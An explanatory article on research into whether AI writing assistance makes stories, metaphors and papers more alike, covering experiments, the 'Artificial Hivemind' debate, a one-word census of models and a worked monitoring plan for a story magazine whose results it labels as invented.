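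Average similarity doesn't require anyone to sort the work by idea, but it also reflects topic, length and phrasing. The effective number of ideas is easier to interpret, but it depends on how finely people sort. For example, they might count a key from a grandmother and a key from an uncle as one idea or two.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) used this design in an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether AI had been involved.

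Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and for publication. The writers who had scored lowest on an earlier word-association test gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 with five. Doshi and Hauser express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI, which doesn't mean the stories were 10% more alike. The change is statistically clear but small, and the figures don't show whether an editor would notice it.

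Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using AI, so no writer has a reason to stop, even though the stories become more alike.

### Ideas, wording and effort

Later experiments tested which kinds of help make work more alike. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, then explain the metaphors. Some worked alone, and some got five suggested metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. The rest wrote their own metaphor and got suggestions only for the explanation. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the centre of the others in its group.

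| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Non-native speakers working alone produced the most varied work, but their lead in variety was no longer detectable once AI suggested the metaphors. Dong and Yakura conclude that people should supply the ideas and let AI refine them.

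In the group with suggested explanations, the metaphors stayed varied, as one would expect, because the AI never touched them. But when the researchers measured metaphors and explanations together, this group's writing was also more alike than that of people without AI, and at least as alike as that of the group with suggested metaphors. Help with wording can therefore leave ideas varied while making the prose more uniform.

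The suggestions also improved weak metaphors more than strong ones. In ratings by 351 people, the suggestions raised novelty and surprise mostly among the lowest-rated metaphors, and for non-native speakers, only among those.

Dong and Yakura then had three models write the metaphors instead, using a description of each participant that included age, education and first language. The metaphors in every simulated group were more alike than those in any human group. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 75.3% as much variety as people writing without AI. Setting GPT-4o mini's randomness to its maximum raised variety, but it also made about one word in seven gibberish. Simulated readers like these would therefore be a poor way for a magazine to estimate how varied real entries would be.

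Manh Hung Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, got a different result when AI supplied the ideas. People who took ideas from a model but wrote the text themselves produced slightly less varied stories than people working alone, but more varied hypotheses about puzzles such as stars vanishing from the sky. A story leaves the writer room to move away from a suggestion, whereas a suggested metaphor is nearly the whole text. Length can't be the full explanation, though, because hypotheses are short too. The experiment should be repeated, since it used only four puzzles, with 50 answers for each setting.

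In most of the settings tested, the work stayed more varied when each suggestion came from one of five models playing a variety of characters than when a single model made every suggestion.

How alike people's work becomes also depends on their effort. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people use GPT-5 mini freely to write short stories or a sales pitch for a camera. The model's own drafts were very similar, and the stories often began with "I woke up". Participants' changes recovered much of the lost variety. Those who could win a bonus for originality pasted in less AI text, and their pitches were more varied than those of people rewarded for quality. The smaller story experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been chance. Even with the bonus, people using AI wrote less varied texts than people writing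 alone. People who knew AI tools well relied on them more and wrote more similar texts.

Nearly all of this research looks at people who do the work themselves with some help from AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that AI increasingly does most of the work while a person contributes at one stage, and few experiments have varied which stage that is.

### Why the loss can come late

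Variety doesn't fall steadily as more people adopt AI. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for this. Pick two works at random from a population in which a share *x* of people use AI. The average difference between the works is

$$V(x) = (1-x)^2 V_{\text{people}} + x^2 V_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x) V_{\text{between}}$$

The three parts cover pairs in which neither person used AI, pairs in which both did, and mixed pairs. Suppose the average difference is 0.60 among people working alone, 0.40 among AI users and 0.60 between the groups. If half the population uses AI, the average difference is

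$$0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.55$$

If everyone uses AI, diversity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The first half of the population to adopt it lowers diversity by 0.05, and the second half lowers it by another 0.15. At 30% adoption, only 9% of the eventual loss has appeared. A population's work can therefore still look varied even when the tool that many of its members are starting to use makes their work much more alike.

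If AI-assisted work differs enough from unassisted work, variety can rise at first as more people use AI, because pairs with one of each differ so much. In some settings, Nguyen and colleagues found the most variety when only part of the population used AI. They calculated this by mixing works from separate groups, not by observing a real population adopt AI.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

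Using several models may not help much if the models resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, with each model answering each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models returned the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both were Qwen models from the same developer.

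In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. They described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warned that such sameness could narrow human thought over the long term, and called for changes in how developers train models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The weaver appeared in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and the many rarer comparisons included a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

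The answers formed one big cluster with a tail, not two clusters as described. For someone who asks for one metaphor, that is no better, because much of the tail came from five models that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river and the effective number fell to 1.86. In a set of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, 90.2% used the river.

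The objection to the similarity threshold is stronger. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and the similarity of those pairs is about 0.1. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and a format. (Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in one version of their paper that these pairs are "not a matched baseline".) Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

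A score above 0.8 therefore can't show by itself that two answers share an idea. But some of the effect remains, since 61.2% of same-request pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Neither side measured how varied people's answers would be. The river has been a metaphor for time since at least Heraclitus, so perhaps most people would choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models. That problem will probably get worse, which makes collections of older writing valuable.

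The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried one way of adding randomness to the choice of words, found that most of the similarity remained, and concluded that developers need to act during training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one had shown that this method increases variety, and that the first paper didn't test any change in training. They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five rewordings raised variety as measured with embeddings.

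However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 with the best rewordings, an increase that could be due to chance. More answers also became impossible to classify, so some of the extra variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

Jiang and colleagues have shown that models from many developers often give similar answers to the same open-ended request, but not that models are more alike than people or that using them narrows how people think. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the original measure overstated the similarity. They haven't shown, and don't claim to have shown, that models are varied.

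### One word, 105 models

A simpler test doesn't use embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees, and also simply to pick a word. Nearly every model got all 96 requests, usually eight times each. Parikh counted two answers as the same only if the words matched after merging plurals and spelling variants.

When asked to "Name a tree", the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 cases, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

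For 20 of the categories, the models can also be compared with people, because psychologists had already recorded the first example that came to people's minds. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. For trees it was oak in both groups, but only 31% of people said it. If three people each ask a randomly chosen model to name a tree, there is an 86% chance that all three get "oak", compared with 3% if they each ask a randomly chosen person.

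For 14 categories, Parikh had the full range of human answers and could give each model a single vote. The average effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The comparison has weaknesses. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004 and listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one. In two of the 20 categories the people were more uniform than the models, though for occupations the gap was only one percentage point. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which the models almost never did. But the models were much more uniform across the other categories, and a broader sample of people would probably have been even more varied than these students.

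Asking models for something unusual leads to a different common answer. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of their answers were "durian". Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to agree on the second most common. When models named a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. So users who ask for "something less obvious" may all get the same suggestion.

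It does no harm when every model outputs "oak", and Parikh doesn't test whether the same tendency affects longer work. A story involves hundreds of choices, and people can change any of them. The census is strong evidence that models share defaults, but the experiments with writers are better evidence of how much those defaults affect finished work.

### Published work

Studies of real publications have no randomly assigned group without access to AI, so they usually compare new work with older work. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The papers' vocabulary became more varied after chatbots spread, with variety rising 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 by one measure that adjusts for length.

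A wider vocabulary within each paper doesn't show that papers differ more from each other, since every author could be using the same wider vocabulary. Kosch and colleagues therefore also counted four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. From 2009 to 2020, these made up about 0.39% of all four-word phrases. The figure rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small, began before authors could have used ChatGPT, and ended just when AI use was probably most common, so it's poor evidence that AI made the papers more alike.

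Anyone attempting a similar count can learn from two of its mistakes. An early version showed a false decline because it compared fewer papers from recent years than from earlier ones. In another version, the phrases most shared among papers from 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice.

Other evidence is mixed. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research that found declining variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a public contest in which people working alone submitted solutions that were more novel, but less feasible and valuable, than those from people working with AI. But *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that creators who used AI image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't, and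 that the group contributing new ideas became more varied over time.

New ideas can appear while the effective number of ideas falls. Suppose 100 pictures contain 20 ideas, with five pictures each. After AI arrives, there are 1,000 pictures and 30 ideas, but 710 of the pictures share one idea and the other 29 ideas have ten pictures each. The number of ideas has risen by half, while the effective number has fallen from 20 to about 4.8. A patient search can now find more ideas, but someone who looks at ten random pictures will see about seven with the same idea.

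### When sameness is a loss

Sameness is often useful. Road signs and websites work better when they follow shared conventions. If a thousand people send their aunts nearly identical thank-you letters, each aunt gets only one, so she doesn't see the repetition. Sourati and colleagues also cite evidence that AI can make messages more efficient and friendlier, which may matter more to the people writing to each other than whether strangers write the same way.

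Invention is different because it depends on people trying different things. Suppose ten teams look for a way to keep milk fresh without a fridge, and each approach has a 10% chance of working. If the teams try ten unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If an AI system steers them all to the same approach, the chance is 10%. The variety would be worth some loss in average quality, because only one approach has to work.

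Sameness also makes some kinds of writing less informative. Universities ask for personal essays to learn how applicants differ. Sourati and colleagues describe essays converging on the kind of story that institutions like. If every applicant writes about learning resilience from a sports injury, the essays no longer help the university choose, however well written they are.

Art is a harder case. One could argue that readers lose nothing if 300 of the 600 stories in the magazine's competition are about grandmothers, since nobody will read them all and a reader only needs a few good ones. Shared forms have also often been good for art. Thousands of poets have written sonnets, and readers enjoy knowing what to expect.

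But readers don't all want the same few stories, and if most writers move towards the most popular idea, readers who wanted something else lose out. Poets who share the sonnet form also remain free to choose what to say, while writers who take a suggested plot give up part of that choice. A second story about a grandmother's key can still be good, though the tenth will probably give a regular reader less than the first did.

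Variety isn't always worth pursuing, however. Gibberish is varied, and a rule against AI would take the most help away from writers who find stories hardest to write. Sameness is usually harmless unless someone sees many of the works together or depends on the differences between them, in which case it's reasonable to measure it.

### A monitoring plan for the magazine

Suppose the magazine gets about 1,200 stories a month and wants to offer entrants its own AI assistant, which suggests ideas and comments on drafts. The editors want to know whether the assistant will make the stories too similar.

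The magazine needs a baseline that the assistant can't have affected. Everyone who wants to use the assistant enters a draw. Half get it this month, and the other half wait until next month. Some of those who wait may use another chatbot, so the magazine also reuses a theme from 2019, "A key", and compares the new entries with the old ones.

The sample is 200 stories from each of the three groups, one per person. Two readers sort the stories by main idea, following a written guide and without knowing which group each story came from. They first sort the same 50 stories separately to check that they agree. The magazine also measures average similarity, after cutting every story to the same length and removing any text that its entry form adds. It always uses the same embedding model, because scores from different models aren't comparable.

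Before they see any results, the editors decide that they will change the assistant if it lowers the effective number of ideas by 25% or more compared with the waiting group. They chose 25% because the number had varied by up to 15% between random samples of the same size from the 2019 entries. To check whether a fall could be due to chance, they redraw both samples at random a thousand times, allowing repeats, and count the fall as real only if it appears in at least 975 of the draws. If similarity rises but the number of ideas doesn't fall, they will read some of the stories side by side before acting, because the cause may be shared phrasing.

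The results are invented.

| | 2019 | Waiting for the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common idea | 18% | 20% | 45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 10.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Average similarity | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Editors' average mark out of 10 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The stories written with the assistant are better on average, but their effective number of ideas is 46% lower, and it is lower in nearly all of the thousand draws. The waiting group is close to the 2019 entries, so other chatbots don't seem to have had much effect yet.

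Only 30% of entrants used the assistant this month, so the competition as a whole still looks varied. One editor suggests waiting until readers complain. But if the loss of variety grows as in the earlier example, most of it would come after the assistant had become popular, when removing the assistant would be harder.

The editors want to keep the improvement in quality, so they change when the assistant offers ideas. It now asks what the writer has in mind and helps develop that. If the writer has nothing in mind, it draws a suggestion at random from several models and skips any idea it has already given to five people. The magazine also adds a small prize for the most unusual story.

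The next theme is "A bridge", and the editors again draw lots among the new applicants. This time the effective number of ideas is 14% lower with the assistant than without it, and the stories still get slightly better marks. The drop is within the limit, so the magazine keeps the new version. It will repeat the test every six months and whenever a developer replaces one of the models.
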